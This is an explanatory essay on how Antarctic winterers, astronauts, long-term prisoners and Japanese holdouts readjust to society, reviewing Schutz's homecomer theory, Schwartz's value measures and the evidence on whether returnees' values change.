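# How people readjust to society after long isolation

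## Who comes back from long isolation, and why is return hard?

Reentry is the return to one's home society after a long absence and the readjustment that follows. Soldiers, emigrants and exchange students go through it, and sociologists have written about it at least since the Second World War. Most of that writing is about people who lived in another large society while they were away. A smaller body of work is about people who were almost entirely cut off from society: crews who winter at Antarctic stations, astronauts, people released after decades in prison, and the few Japanese soldiers who stayed hidden long after their country surrendered in 1945. The word "returnee" covers all of them.

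The experience of people who return from long isolation also bears on the far more speculative case of brain emulations. A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. Writers on the subject ask whether an emulation that ran much faster than a human brain could stay in touch with people for whom hardly any time had passed.

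### Four kinds of absence

The four groups experience different kinds of isolation. *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people* (Nash, Leane and Norris, 2022), a study of Australian Antarctic staff during the pandemic, defines isolation as physical separation from others and from one's usual social network. A prisoner meets only half of that definition, since he has lost his network but has people around him all day. A winter-over, meaning a stay at an Antarctic station through the months when nobody can normally arrive or leave, comes closer, though each Australian station still has 15 to 25 people. A holdout, a soldier who stayed in hiding or kept fighting after his country had surrendered, might end up completely alone.

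| Group | Usual length of absence | Contact with home | Company | Chosen? | Change at home meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter crews | About 8 to 15 months | Phone, email and internet, but no way out in winter | A dozen to a few dozen colleagues, more at the largest stations | Yes | Little in most years |
| Astronauts | About six months; a year or more for a few | Frequent calls, video and email | A handful of crewmates | Yes | Little |
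| People released after decades in prison | Commonly 20 years or more | Letters, visits and monitored calls, often dwindling | Many prisoners and staff | No | Great: new technology, dead parents, grown children |
| Japanese holdouts | Up to nearly 30 years after 1945 | Almost none; some took leaflets for enemy tricks | A few comrades, for some in the end nobody | Partly: they had orders, and feared capture | Very great: defeat, occupation, a new constitution, an economic boom |

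These groups are hard to compare because the longest absences in the table also had the poorest contact and were not freely chosen. If holdouts had a harder time than astronauts, we can't tell from the table whether the cause was the length of the absence, the lack of contact or the compulsion. The groups were also selected differently. National Antarctic programmes put their winter crews through rigorous physical and psychological tests, as Nash and colleagues describe, and space agencies are even more selective, but prisoners are not chosen for their ability to cope. A smooth return from the South Pole is therefore partly due to the selection of people likely to cope well.

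The research is uneven too. *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration* (Pagnini, Manzey and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by experts invited by the European Space Agency, lists the time after a mission among the neglected topics. The experts found little empirical information on how astronauts cope during their return, and only anecdotes about the Moon missions. These suggest that the crews found it hard to process the experience afterwards.

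### Schutz's homecomer

Many later writers on reentry begin with "The Homecomer", a short essay Alfred Schutz published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in March 1945, when millions of soldiers were about to go home. Schutz was a phenomenologist, a philosopher who starts from how the world appears to the people living in it. He fled Austria after Hitler annexed it and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz*, emigrated to the United States in 1939. *Homecoming*, a sociology dissertation by Hall (1992), goes through the essay's argument step by step.

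Schutz describes home as a way of life that its members take for granted. They know the routines, can predict one another, and can break off a conversation in the morning and pick it up at supper. When a soldier leaves, this ends, and he and his family know each other mostly from memory, which tends to replace a particular person with a type. The family thinks of "our boy at the front", and he thinks of them as they sat at the table on the last evening. Each also has experiences the other cannot share, and these change what matters to them, including how they see their common past. When the soldier returns, he expects home to be as he left it, and his family expects him to be the same person. They have kept his old place open, but he may not want it, or may want to use what he has learned since.

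Schutz wrote that the homecomer, unlike a stranger arriving in a new country, expects familiar surroundings, so he is unprepared when they seem strange.

The claim about expectations is the more useful one because it could explain why some returns go badly and others don't. It implies that the difficulty depends on the gap between what a person finds and what he expected to find, which may be quite different from how much home has changed. A returnee who knows that everything has changed could have an easier time than one who faces smaller changes and expects none. The other claim is more general. Schutz held that even without any difference in experience a complete restoration would be an "unrealizable ideal", because time itself adds new experience and changes how people see the old. That is surely true, but it is just as true of someone who has been away for a weekend, so it cannot explain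 why some returns are harder than others.

Return can also be hard for people who make the opposite mistake from Schutz's soldier and expect home to have changed. *When You Have Lived in a Different Culture*, a study of people returning from abroad, opens by quoting a 20-year-old American student who had spent 11 months in England. She had expected everyone at home to have changed in the ways that she had, and was shocked to find them doing the same things as before.

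Psychologists call this reaction reverse culture shock, the disorientation and distress that people feel in their own culture after time in another. Some of the reentry literature suggests that it can be worse than the shock of going abroad, and one well-known model plots adjustment as a W, with a second dip after the return. But the people in these studies are mostly students, expatriates and similar groups who had learned to live in a second culture. Winter crews resemble them to a degree. Nash and colleagues describe how people of different backgrounds arrive at a station, split into subgroups and then settle into a shared identity with its own norms, forming what they call a microculture. The concept applies poorly to a holdout, since a man alone in a forest has no second culture to miss.

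Ahern, Worthen and colleagues (2015) found some support for Schutz's account when they interviewed 24 American veterans in California between 2009 and 2011 for *The Challenges of Afghanistan and Iraq Veterans' Transition from Military to Civilian Life*. Nineteen felt disconnected from people at home, including friends and family, and one said that he could tell stories all night without his family really grasping them. Most of the families were trying hard to help, but the veterans had trouble using that help because it came from people who had not been there. This support for Schutz is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had adopted his theory as their framework before they began, the sample was small, and it included nobody who had stayed at home. Clinicians have nonetheless taken up the theory. *Meaning(s) of transition(s) from military to civilian life*, a review written with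 clinical settings in mind, uses it to understand the obstacles service members face after a separation.

Hall raises different objections. Schutz considered in depth only people who return for good to the place they came from, and he assumed that they had longed to go back. Hall interviewed 30 people, most of them American professionals who visited their home towns, and argues that a homecoming may be a duty or something a person dreads. The home may also no longer exist, because someone has sold the house or knocked it down. This last objection is serious for people who leave prison after decades. Schutz's mechanism depends on each side having expectations of the other, and a man of sixty whose parents have died and whose wife remarried long ago may find that nobody still expects him back.

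"Home" can also mean more than one set of people. Deliberately Considered's *Gilad Shalit Comes Home* (2011) applied Schutz's essay to an Israeli soldier whom Hamas had held for five years and four months. The army met him first and put him in uniform, and he saluted the prime minister before he got back to his parents. A nation and a family may expect rather different people, and the holdouts, who came home to crowds and cameras, had to deal with both.

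### Missing skills, damaged relationships, different values

"He can't adjust" may describe any of three problems. The returnee may have a skill gap, meaning he can't do or doesn't know things that became common while he was away. His relationships may have broken or grown distant. Or he may have a value gap, meaning he and his home society differ on what is important. A skill gap calls for teaching, and a damaged relationship calls for time together. It is much less obvious how to respond to a value gap, or whether anyone should try to close it.

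British prisoners of war could return knowing little about what had happened while they were captive. *Barbed wire disease*, a history of how such prisoners understood the mental effects of captivity, describes one returned man, Collie, who knew nothing of wartime events. In a military hospital he was nicknamed "Rip Van Winkle", after the man in the story who sleeps for twenty years. Collie wrote that the country a prisoner had spent years looking forward to no longer existed. His remedy included a rest centre where returned men could catch up on what they had missed.

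Other cases are less clear. "The Stranger", a second essay by Schutz, reprinted next to "The Homecomer" in his *Collected Papers II* (1976), helps to explain why people so often mistake a missing skill for a difference in values. Schutz describes everyday social knowledge as a stock of recipes, which people can use without understanding them, just as they can use a telephone without knowing how it works. People follow recipes to get the results they want, and they also use them to interpret others, assuming that anyone who follows a given recipe wants the result that goes with it. These habits work only if, among other conditions, life goes on as before and everyone shares the same recipes.

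A man who leaves prison after thirty years may not answer his daughter's text messages because he isn't used to the phone yet. She assumes that someone with a phone who doesn't reply doesn't care, so she concludes that family matters little to him. She has mistaken a lack of skill for a difference in values, and this may soon damage their relationship. The father can make the same mistake when he sees a table full of people looking at screens and decides that nobody cares about company any more, although half of them are talking to a friend.

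The veterans' complaints in Ahern and colleagues show how hard it can be to sort the causes of a difficult return. One had worked as a military medical technician and could not get civilian employers to accept his certificate, which is a fault in the rules rather than in his skills or values. The clinical review of military transitions mentions another external cause, the weak economy that many recent veterans came home to. Another veteran lost his temper with people who talked back and made excuses. He gave a reason that points to a habit from war, where lives depended on things getting done, although his reaction looks like a difference in values. He said that he couldn't deal with the leeway "initially". Ten of the 24 veterans missed a sense of purpose, among them a woman in her mid-fifties who longed for common goals and for the way people had set their own agendas aside. Her difficulty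 is more likely to reflect a gap in values, since no course or certificate would have supplied what she missed.

These cases suggest a rough test. If the difference fades after someone has taught the returnee the new recipes and a few months have passed, it was probably never a difference in values.

### How to measure a value gap

To go beyond a rough test, researchers need a way to measure values. The most widely used one comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 proposed ten basic values, each defined by the kind of goal behind it. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of experiments on value change, describes them along these lines.

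| Value | What a person who ranks it high is after |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that harm others or break social rules |
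| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The good of the people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and concern for all people and for nature |

Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, are compatible, while values on opposite sides conflict, so a person who pursues power will often have to neglect benevolence. Almost everybody finds all ten somewhat desirable, but people rank them differently.

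Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures this order indirectly. Respondents read short descriptions of an imaginary person and rate how much that person is like them, on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One of the portraits for self-direction begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." The researcher averages the answers for each value and then subtracts the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire, because some people agree with nearly everything. For example, a woman might average 4.0 overall and 5.5 on benevolence before she leaves, which gives +1.5, and 3.5 overall and 5.0 on benevolence after she returns. Both averages have dropped, perhaps because she is tired, but the difference is still +1.5, so benevolence is as important to her relative to her other values as it was before.

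People who never left town also disagree with each other, often widely. A returnee's scores therefore show a value gap only if they differ from the scores of comparable people at home by more than those people's scores usually differ from one another.

A review by Russo and colleagues suggests that we shouldn't expect people's values to change much. Values shift most in adolescence and become fairly stable from young adulthood on, though they do change after upheavals such as migration, war or the birth of a child. The review found 25 experiments, mostly with university students, that tried to change people's values and had some success. Only two waited as long as four weeks or three months before measuring again. An event can make a value more prominent in someone's mind for a while without changing it in the long run, so a questionnaire given the week after a landing may capture only a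 temporary reaction. Researchers who looked for value change in space-station crews faced the same difficulty.

### Who moved, the returnee or home?

A value gap can exist because the returnee changed, because home changed, or because the two differed from the start. If both change in the same way, as when a prisoner and his old neighbours all grow more cautious with age, the changes can cancel out. People who apply to spend a winter in Antarctica presumably rank stimulation differently from most people in their home towns, so without a measurement from before departure, nobody can tell what effect the winter had on their values.

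When winter crews and astronauts return with values that no longer match their society's, it is probably they who have changed, because a society seldom changes its values within a year. There are exceptions, such as the pandemic. Some of the Australians whom Nash and colleagues studied had left for Antarctica before it began, and the doctor at an Indian station told the press that he could not imagine a whole world in masks. But these people had mostly missed new knowledge and habits, so theirs was largely a skill gap.

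The reverse is true of holdouts. Japan had taught these men to rank obedience and sacrifice for the emperor above their own lives, and it stopped teaching that after 1945. A soldier who still followed his orders in 1970 had kept those values while his country's changed. Decades in hiding no doubt changed him in other ways, but Japan seems to have changed much more.

People who have served decades in prison are the hard case, because both they and society have changed. Changes in society account for nearly all of the gap in skills, but it is unclear whether society's changes or the prisoner's own contribute more to the gap in values. Someone who goes in at 19 would have changed by 50 anyway. Prison also imposes its own rules on him and keeps him from many of the ordinary events, such as raising a child, that tend to shift people's values outside.

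### What counts as a successful return

Studies of returnees use different yardsticks, and five of them matter most:

- wellbeing, which covers mood, mental health and satisfaction with life
- relationships with family, friends and partners
- work, or some other occupation that supports the person
- reoffending, which applies only to people who leave prison
- shared values, meaning that the returnee and the people around him rank the important things in a roughly similar way

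Different measures of readjustment can give different results. One young veteran in Ahern and colleagues' study searched for work for two months before finding a job in a surplus store. He would count as a success in an employment survey, and he was grateful for the job, but he also concluded from it that his time in Iraq "just didn't matter". Similarly, a man who leaves prison at 65 and never breaks the law again counts as a success in crime statistics, even if he spends his days alone in a rented room.

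Many Antarctic staff go south repeatedly, drawn by the place and the comradeship, according to Nash and colleagues. Their employer can fairly count this as a good outcome, since experienced people are willing to return, but their families may doubt that they have readjusted to life at home.

Shared values are the most doubtful of the five measures. A returnee, like many people who have never been away, can be content, employed and well loved while disagreeing with his neighbours about nearly everything. He can also adopt their opinions out of loneliness. A questionnaire would then show the gap in values closing, but it would take a measure of wellbeing to show how agreeing had hurt him.

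## How do Antarctic winter crews fare after they go home?

Researchers have studied Antarctic winter crews mainly to learn about life at the stations. Yet these crews should be the easiest returnees to study, because new ones leave and come back on a schedule every year, and doctors and psychologists examine most of them before they go. Palinkas (1985), in *Health and Performance of Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel*, remarked that very little was known about winterers once they were back in "the real world". The subject is still neglected. Van Puyvelde, Gijbels and colleagues (2022), in *Living on the edge*, interviewed 24 people who had lived at polar stations, joined polar treks or taken part in simulated space missions. The interviews had sections on training, coping in small teams and advice for future crews, but none on coming home.

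### The first days and months

Alexander Kumar, a British doctor, wintered in 2012 at Concordia, a French-Italian station deep inside East Antarctica, as part of a European Space Agency experiment. After the last plane left in February, he spent nine months there with eleven other men and one woman, three of those months in darkness. He later described his return to England in the magazine Nautilus. He had trouble choosing between a skinny latte and a caramel mint mocha. At a reunion, he found it hard to connect with friends and relatives, and his mood shifted between anxious and underwhelmed. The hills of Derbyshire, near where he grew up, looked different than he remembered.

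One winter crew member was glad to be home and at first felt only slightly detached, but the detachment grew over the following weeks, so tiredness alone probably doesn't explain it. He made himself keep appointments and go to work even when it was uncomfortable. He didn't feel normal for months, and the urge to return to Antarctica took longer to fade. He doesn't regret any of it. When he visited the house where he had learned to walk, he saw it differently, and he now feels closer to it than ever.

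Kumar's complaints probably have different causes. His trouble with a coffee menu comes from a lost habit, which is presumably among the first things to come back. His distance from friends and relatives comes from strained relationships. His wish to return to Antarctica could reflect a value gap, or he may just have liked it there. One of his crewmates has since gone south for a fourth winter, and Kumar suspects that the man may no longer feel at home where he came from. But Kumar also mentions more ordinary reasons for wintering, such as earning a salary with nothing to spend it on.

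He is only one witness, and he knew the literature on reverse culture shock when he wrote, which may have coloured his memory. But Oliver also found, in a 1979 dissertation cited by Palinkas, that adjustment problems and "culture shock" were common among people who had left a winter crew.

Some of this distress may begin before anyone leaves the station, so a returnee who seems to be struggling with home may still be recovering from the winter. *On the Ice*, Palinkas's overview of four decades of research, describes interviews with the 1989 winter crew at McMurdo, a large American station. About 62% reported feeling depressed over the winter, 64% had sleep problems, and half had difficulty with concentration or memory. Most of these symptoms were mild, but about 5% of winterers have symptoms serious enough to count as a psychiatric disorder. Van Puyvelde and colleagues cite a higher figure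 from other work, 12.5% after deployment.

In *The right stuff*, Le Roy, Martin-Krumm and colleagues (2024) followed 17 winterers through a year at Dumont d'Urville, a French coastal station, and tested them again two days after their return. The winterers' mood was better than at any earlier test and they were keener to work, but their morale had dropped and they had become less aware of bodily sensations. The researchers concluded that the return seems to leave people ambivalent, lost and short of confidence.

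These conclusions rest on very few people. Only eight of the 17 took the last test, because the crew did not all travel back on the same voyage. Pandemic rules prevented testing before departure, so the first measurements were taken on the day the crew arrived at the station. There was no later test because the winterers' contracts ended when they got back. With dozens of measures and eight people, a few scores will shift by chance. The researchers also compared winterers who had shown more signs of distress at the start with those who had shown fewer, but the two groups' labels seem to be swapped between the text and the tables, so it is safer to ignore that comparison. Two days is also very early to measure readjustment, since Kumar's detachment was still growing weeks after he landed.

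### Life at home seems to matter more than the season on the ice

Australian evidence covers a more useful period. Between 2005 and 2010, researchers recruited 383 expeditioners (277 men and 106 women) from the Australian Antarctic programme, which uses "expeditioner" for anyone it sends south, whether or not they stay for the winter. The researchers examined scores on the Changes in Outlook Questionnaire two and 12 months after the expeditioners returned. The questionnaire asks people how their view of life has changed since an event, for better and for worse.

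At both points, factors from before departure and after return predicted who had changed for better or worse, but experiences on the ice did not. The predictors differed between people with partners and single people. The researchers concluded that programmes should offer help before, during and after the stay, and should take into account whether the person has a partner.

The result suggests that how hard the season was mattered less than people's lives before they left and after they returned. An expeditioner who quarrelled with the station leader all winter, for example, was no more likely to come home changed for the worse. The result doesn't show that Antarctica leaves people unchanged, because everyone in the sample had been there. If a stay changed all of them by the same amount, nothing about the stay would predict who changed more.

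This agrees with Schutz's account, in which the trouble arises when the homecomer and the people at home meet again, but it doesn't confirm his more specific claim about expectations. Relationship status could matter for several reasons. Someone with a partner returns to a household that has run without them, perhaps well, and has to find a place in it. A single person doesn't have to do this, but may also have nobody at home to notice that something is wrong.

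The factors after return are the hardest to interpret, because quarrels at home can make a person gloomy but may also result from gloom. The sample also didn't include people who had stayed in Australia. In any 12 months some people lose a job, lose a parent or fall in love, so part of the change that expeditioners reported would have happened anyway. A list of predictors also can't show how large the changes were, or whether good ones outnumbered bad ones. The practical lesson still holds, because a programme has more control over a person's preparation and homecoming, including debriefing and the choice between ship and plane, than over the Antarctic winter.

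### Do people grow, or do they say that they have grown?

Many winterers think the experience did them good. Kokun and Bakhmutova (2024), in *Salutogenic outcomes and their personality predictors in participants of year-long Antarctic expeditions*, surveyed 62 people who had spent at least a year at Vernadsky, the Ukrainian station. "Salutogenic" means producing health. The survey used a questionnaire that psychologists developed to study growth after trauma. It has 25 statements, such as "I can better appreciate each day", and respondents rate how much each change resulted from their time in Antarctica, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (to a very great degree).

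The average growth score was 2.63, just above the middle of the scale. People reported the most growth in new possibilities for their lives (2.92) and personal strength (2.80), and the least in relations to others (2.35). Depending on the kind of growth, between 55% and 71% scored in the range the researchers call moderate to high. The researchers compared these results with an earlier survey by Blight and Norris of 225 expeditioners from about ten countries, whose average was 2.29. Those expeditioners also reported more growth in personal strength (2.91) than in relations to others (2.00).

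The scores may be unreliable. The scale starts at "no change", so someone the winter had made bitter could only answer zero. Respondents also had to remember what they had been like before they went. For the Ukrainians, the time since their last expedition ranged from seven or eight months to 24 years, with an average of nine years. Those who had been home longer tended to report more growth, though the correlation was weak (0.27, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Kokun and Bakhmutova suggest that people may gradually become more aware of the benefits, but it is at least as likely that they remember a hard year more favourably as time passes.

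The best predictor of reported growth was professional hardiness, meaning commitment to one's work, a sense of control over it and a readiness to take on challenges. But people who were more prone to anxiety and mood swings also reported more growth. Hardy people may learn more from a winter, or they may describe themselves favourably on any questionnaire. Because the survey collected all the answers at once, it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

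The researchers reached 64 former expeditioners, and only two refused to take part. But 176 people had wintered at Vernadsky over the 25 years. At least six had died, and those who had lost touch with the programme may well remember it less fondly.

In an earlier study, *Changes in expeditioners' personality measures during 1 year Antarctic expeditions* (2022), the same two psychologists, Kokun and Bakhmutova, tested people at different points in an expedition instead of asking them to look back. They studied 56 people from five crews at Vernadsky between 2016 and 2021. Over the year, 8 of 26 measures of personality and behaviour towards others changed significantly, and the researchers judged all eight changes unfavourable. People became more competitive, domineering and aggressive, and less inclined to accommodate others. They also scored higher on psychoticism, a scale that measures tough-mindedness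 and lack of empathy, not psychosis.

The study used a loose test of significance for some of these changes. With 26 measures and a threshold of one in ten, chance alone would produce two or three significant results. It is unlikely to produce eight, all unfavourable, so these people probably did change over the year. That doesn't show that the changes lasted. A dozen people who can't get away from each other for seven or eight months have reasons to become less accommodating, and they may soften again at home with a family that sometimes gives way to them.

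In the two Ukrainian studies, crews from the same station seemed to get worse when researchers measured them over the year, but better when crew members looked back on it. Both results could be true, because a woman can come home surer of her own strength and also harder to live with. Where the results conflict, the repeated measurements deserve more trust because they didn't rely on crew members remembering what they used to be like.

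### What happened to the US Navy's winterers

Palinkas used US Navy records instead of self-reports to follow the hospital admissions and careers of 327 enlisted men between 1965 and 1979. The men had wintered in Antarctica in the 1960s and early 1970s. He compared them with 2,396 men who had volunteered for the same duty and passed the same psychiatric and psychological screening but had not wintered. This is the strongest design in the field, because most studies of winterers either have no comparison group or use the general population, which was not screened.

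Palinkas counted each man's first hospital admission after screening and adjusted the rates for age. Winterers had 740 first admissions per 10,000 men per year, about a fifth fewer than the 932 in the comparison group. Their rate for mental disorders was 36% lower, but that figure is based on only ten winterers and could be due to chance. The two groups' careers hardly differed. Among winterers, 62% were promoted and 1.5% were demoted, compared with 58% and 1.8% of the others. Unexcused absences were slightly more common among winterers, and desertion was rare in both groups. None of these career and conduct differences was statistically significant.

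The winterers also had significantly fewer admissions for tumours, but only two of them were admitted for one. Palinkas's confidence interval (the range in which the true value plausibly lies) for the ratio of the two groups' rates extends below zero, which is impossible for such a ratio. The method was therefore unsuited to such small numbers, and the result is best ignored.

The overall difference is better supported, but it may not be due to Antarctica. *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* (Palinkas, 1986) provides evidence for this by dividing the same men's records into half-years.

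| Time since screening | Where the winterers were | Winterers admitted | Winterers' rate per 10,000 person-years | Comparison group's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 months | Mostly still at home, before departure | 3 | 105 | 359 | 0.29 |
| 6–12 months | First half-year in Antarctica | 4 | 137 | 345 | 0.40 |
| 12–18 months | Second half-year in Antarctica | 9 | 309 | 478 | 0.65 |
| 18–24 months | First half-year back | 12 | 445 | 519 | 0.86 |
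| 24–30 months | Second half-year back | 14 | 577 | 403 | 1.43 |
| 30 months to 15 years | Rest of their time in the Navy | 114 | 577 | 704 | 0.82 |

The gap was widest before most of the men had set foot in Antarctica, so the winter can't have caused it. Palinkas suggests that men might begin to adjust, and their health to benefit, as soon as they learn they are going. A simpler explanation is that anyone who fell ill between screening and departure would probably have lost his place in the crew and been counted in the comparison group instead. The men who went had therefore stayed healthy until then, and a group selected this way tends to move back towards the ordinary rate over time, as this one did.

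The second half-year at home, about nine months after the end of the winter, is the only period in the table in which the winterers did worse than the comparison group. Fourteen men were hospitalized, compared with about ten expected from the comparison group's rate. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence of trouble readjusting. Men who put off operations until they were home could also have raised the number.

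After that the winterers again had a lower rate than the others, and the difference was statistically significant. It could equally reflect a lasting benefit from the winter or a group that was healthier to begin with. The records make it unlikely that a winter commonly does the kind of damage that puts men in hospital in the years afterwards.

Hospital admission is a crude measure of readjustment, because a man can sleep badly, drink too much and avoid his wife without ever seeing a doctor. The follow-up also ended when a man left the Navy, so the average winterer contributed only about six years. A man so unsettled by Antarctica that he quit would have dropped out of the figures just as his case became most relevant. Those who stayed did not face the kind of return Kumar did, because the Navy still told them where to live and when to get up, and they were probably not the only ones there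 who had been to Antarctica.

Palinkas (1991) also compared winterers with each other in *Effects of Physical and Social Environments on the Health and Well-Being*. Among 358 Navy men, those at stations with harsher surroundings had a lower risk of later hospital admission. He took this as a sign that adapting to extreme conditions may bring some people lasting benefits. This is better evidence than a comparison of winterers with men who stayed behind, because all of these men had passed the final stage of selection and gone. But the same pattern would appear if the Navy had sent its fittest men to its harshest stations.

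Nicoll's master's thesis at the University of Victoria, *Perceived Growth Following Endeavors to Isolated, Confined, and Extreme Environments* (2021), presents this work as a seminal example of how extreme environments can improve health, citing 20% fewer hospital admissions than in the comparison group. The figure is correct, but the half-yearly records show that the winter could account for much less of the difference than this implies.

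### Has anyone measured winterers' values?

Of the studies described here, only Nicoll's measured winterers' values. The others measured mood, personality, outlook or hospital admissions. Nicoll surveyed expeditioners once, after they had come home, about their value priorities and the growth they saw in themselves. Those who ranked universalism higher reported more new possibilities in their lives and more appreciation of life.

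He also collected their own descriptions of how they had changed. They mentioned a closer relationship with nature, which the growth questionnaire's five categories had missed. This is the most direct hint in the literature that a stay in Antarctica might alter a person's values, since concern for nature is part of the value called universalism. But people who already cared a great deal about nature may have been more likely to apply for Antarctica and to be moved by it.

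Palinkas had raised a similar possibility in 1986. He wrote that the small societies of Antarctic stations promote values and traits that help their members cope with isolation, and he offered this as a possible reason for the men's good health, but he did not measure the values. To find out whether people keep such values after they return, researchers would have to give winterers a values questionnaire before departure, as has been done with astronauts, and repeat it two and 12 months after they get home. They would also need a comparison group like the Navy's, made up of people who applied and passed screening but stayed behind. The study would not be difficult to run, and national programmes already gather most of the people needed in one place for screening.

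Until then, the only other evidence is how people behave. Of the 62 Ukrainians in the growth survey, 36 had gone south more than once, and one had gone eight times. Kokun and Bakhmutova cite earlier work by Leon and colleagues, who stressed that many expeditioners go back for another chance to grow and to transform their values. That may be true of some, but others go back for the money or the company, and those who go for the money have much the same priorities as many people who stayed home.

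## Do astronauts' values change in space, and do they change back?

Unlike the Antarctic winterers, twelve astronauts on the International Space Station filled in a values questionnaire before, during and after their stay. Some of their values changed in orbit and had mostly changed back within ten days of landing. Memoirs and interviews suggest that some changes lasted much longer, and astronauts also describe trouble at home that began months after the last questionnaire.

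### Twelve men on the space station

*Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2026) analysed answers that 12 male astronauts gave between 2013 and 2019. The men were 40 to 54 years old and spent 168 to 215 days on the station. Ten had been in space before. Each answered a 21-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire about 60 days before launch, about every 30 days in orbit from the third week on, and once more 7 to 10 days after landing. A positive score means that a man rated a value above his own average.

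The astronauts ranked universalism and benevolence highest, and power and hedonism lowest. Four of the ten values changed in a recognizable way during the missions.

| Value | Average score | Linear term | Quadratic term | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.53 | −0.21 | 0.02 | Fell, then recovered |
| Security | −0.24 | −0.15 (short of significance) | 0.02 | Fell, then recovered |
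| Power | −0.74 | 0.28 | −0.02 | Rose, then fell |
| Hedonism | −0.70 | 0.19 | −0.02 | Rose, then fell |

The linear and quadratic terms together describe a curve. Sandal and Smith numbered the measurement times from 1 to 9 and looked for the equation that best fitted the scores for each value:

score = a + b × t + c × t²

Here t is the number of the measurement, b is the linear term and c is the quadratic term. With b alone, the score would follow a straight line, which c bends into a curve. Although c looks tiny in the table, it multiplies t², which grows from 1 to 81 as t grows from 1 to 9, so its effect grows from slight early in the mission to large near the end. When b and c have opposite signs, the curve reverses direction. Benevolence has a negative b and a positive c, so it drops at first and climbs later. The linear term therefore shows roughly how steeply the curve starts, not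 the overall trend of a mission.

The curve for benevolence reaches its lowest point at t = −b/(2c) = 0.21/0.04, or about the fifth of the nine measurements, which agrees with the researchers' remark that the low point came around the middle of the mission. By then benevolence had fallen by about a third of a point on a six-point scale, although the published terms have so few decimals that a quarter or half a point would fit as well. This is a modest change compared with the standard deviation of the benevolence scores, a measure of how far they typically lay from their average, which was 0.59.

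This pattern is probably more than noise, although it could be a fluke with only 12 men. Sandal and Smith tested two terms for each of ten values, and seven of the 20 tests were significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual threshold. The two terms for a value tend to be significant together, so these seven results are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be.

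Crew changes may explain why the astronauts' concern for their companions was lowest halfway through the mission. Sandal and Smith point out that at about that time three of the station's six crew members normally left, three new ones arrived, and the command changed hands. New groups often compete over who leads and who belongs, which would also explain why the importance they placed on power peaked at the same point. People in confinement also tend to feel worse around the halfway point or soon after, however long the stay, though the evidence for this is mixed. The dip in security is easier to explain, because launch and landing are the dangerous parts of a mission. If these explanations are right, the shifts were responses to the situation on board, and one would expect them to fade once the men had left it.

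The men's values mostly changed back. Shortly after landing, they ranked them in nearly the same order as before launch, except that power had moved up from last place and hedonism had replaced it there. Sandal and Smith interpret power's rise as a greater concern with social recognition. They cite Russian research that used a different method and also found that cosmonauts cared more about dominance and independence after a mission. The change may be real, but the men answered the last questionnaire just after a hero's welcome, which may have affected their answers about status.

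The body is also still recovering at that point. Frank Rubio, who landed in 2023 after 371 days, the longest single American spaceflight, felt mostly recovered within a couple of weeks, according to NASA's *Life After Microgravity*. Station crews train for at least 18 months and spend half of that time away from home, according to *Reentry* (Corley, 2009), an MIT thesis that draws on interviews with astronauts and NASA staff, so the questionnaire before launch did not sample ordinary life either. If a man's priorities had already changed when he became an astronaut, these measurements would miss the change.

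Sandal and Smith had no comparison group on the ground, which they say would have been ideal but was hard to arrange and pay for. They promised the men confidentiality, but acknowledge that some may have hesitated to report tension in case it hurt their careers.

### Why memoirs give a different answer

As Sandal and Smith discuss, the psychologist Peter Suedfeld and his colleagues had come to a different conclusion in 2010, that flying in space had broadened astronauts' values towards the collective good. They had no questionnaires, so they scored 125 astronaut autobiographies, interviews and oral histories for references to values, using a scheme they took from Schwartz. After their flights, the astronauts showed more concern with universalism, spirituality and power.

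Both studies found more emphasis on power after the flight. They disagree about universalism, which didn't change in the questionnaires. (Spirituality is not among the ten values that the questionnaire measures.)

Timing could explain the disagreement. Astronauts may write memoirs years after they return, and a change in outlook could take that long to develop. But their stories could also change while their values stay the same. Astronauts spend months telling audiences what space was like, and Mike Lopez-Alegria told Corley that he had found a good answer to that question only after a great many talks. Another astronaut, Greg Chamitoff, thought spaceflight mostly confirms a view of the Earth as round, beautiful and fragile that everybody already knows from films and advertisements. If he is right, astronauts who talk about the fragile Earth may be describing the experience in terms familiar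 from their culture, whether or not it has changed what they care about.

The two methods also give different results for what astronauts value. In the texts, achievement, enjoyment and self-direction ranked highest. In the questionnaires, achievement scored below the men's own average (−0.31), and hedonism, which is roughly what Suedfeld's team called enjoyment, was near the bottom. A difference in timing is unlikely to explain so large a gap. An astronaut's autobiography is about achieving something, so it mentions achievement often even if the author values other things more. Counting references measures what people talk about, which depends on the subject and the audience as well as their values.

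Another text analysis, *Universal Values of Canadian Astronauts* (Brcic and Della-Rosa, 2011), coded media interviews and journals from seven Canadians. Security was their third most frequent value, compared with seventh among other astronauts, and patriotism was the most common kind of security reference. This shows how much the audience can affect what astronauts say, since Canadians speaking to the press about a taxpayer-funded flight have good reasons to mention Canada. The changes over time were also different. References to achievement and tradition fell during the flight and recovered afterward, while references to stimulation declined throughout.

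But the questionnaires could also have missed a lasting change. Ten of Sandal and Smith's 12 men were on at least their second flight. If seeing the whole Earth for the first time permanently makes people care more about humanity and nature, these ten had already changed before they answered the preflight questionnaire. Universalism was their top value from the start, which fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the profession selects people who can live peacefully with foreigners in a small space. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test first-time flyers and keep testing them for years after landing. Sandal and Smith recommend following crews for longer and using both methods on the same people.

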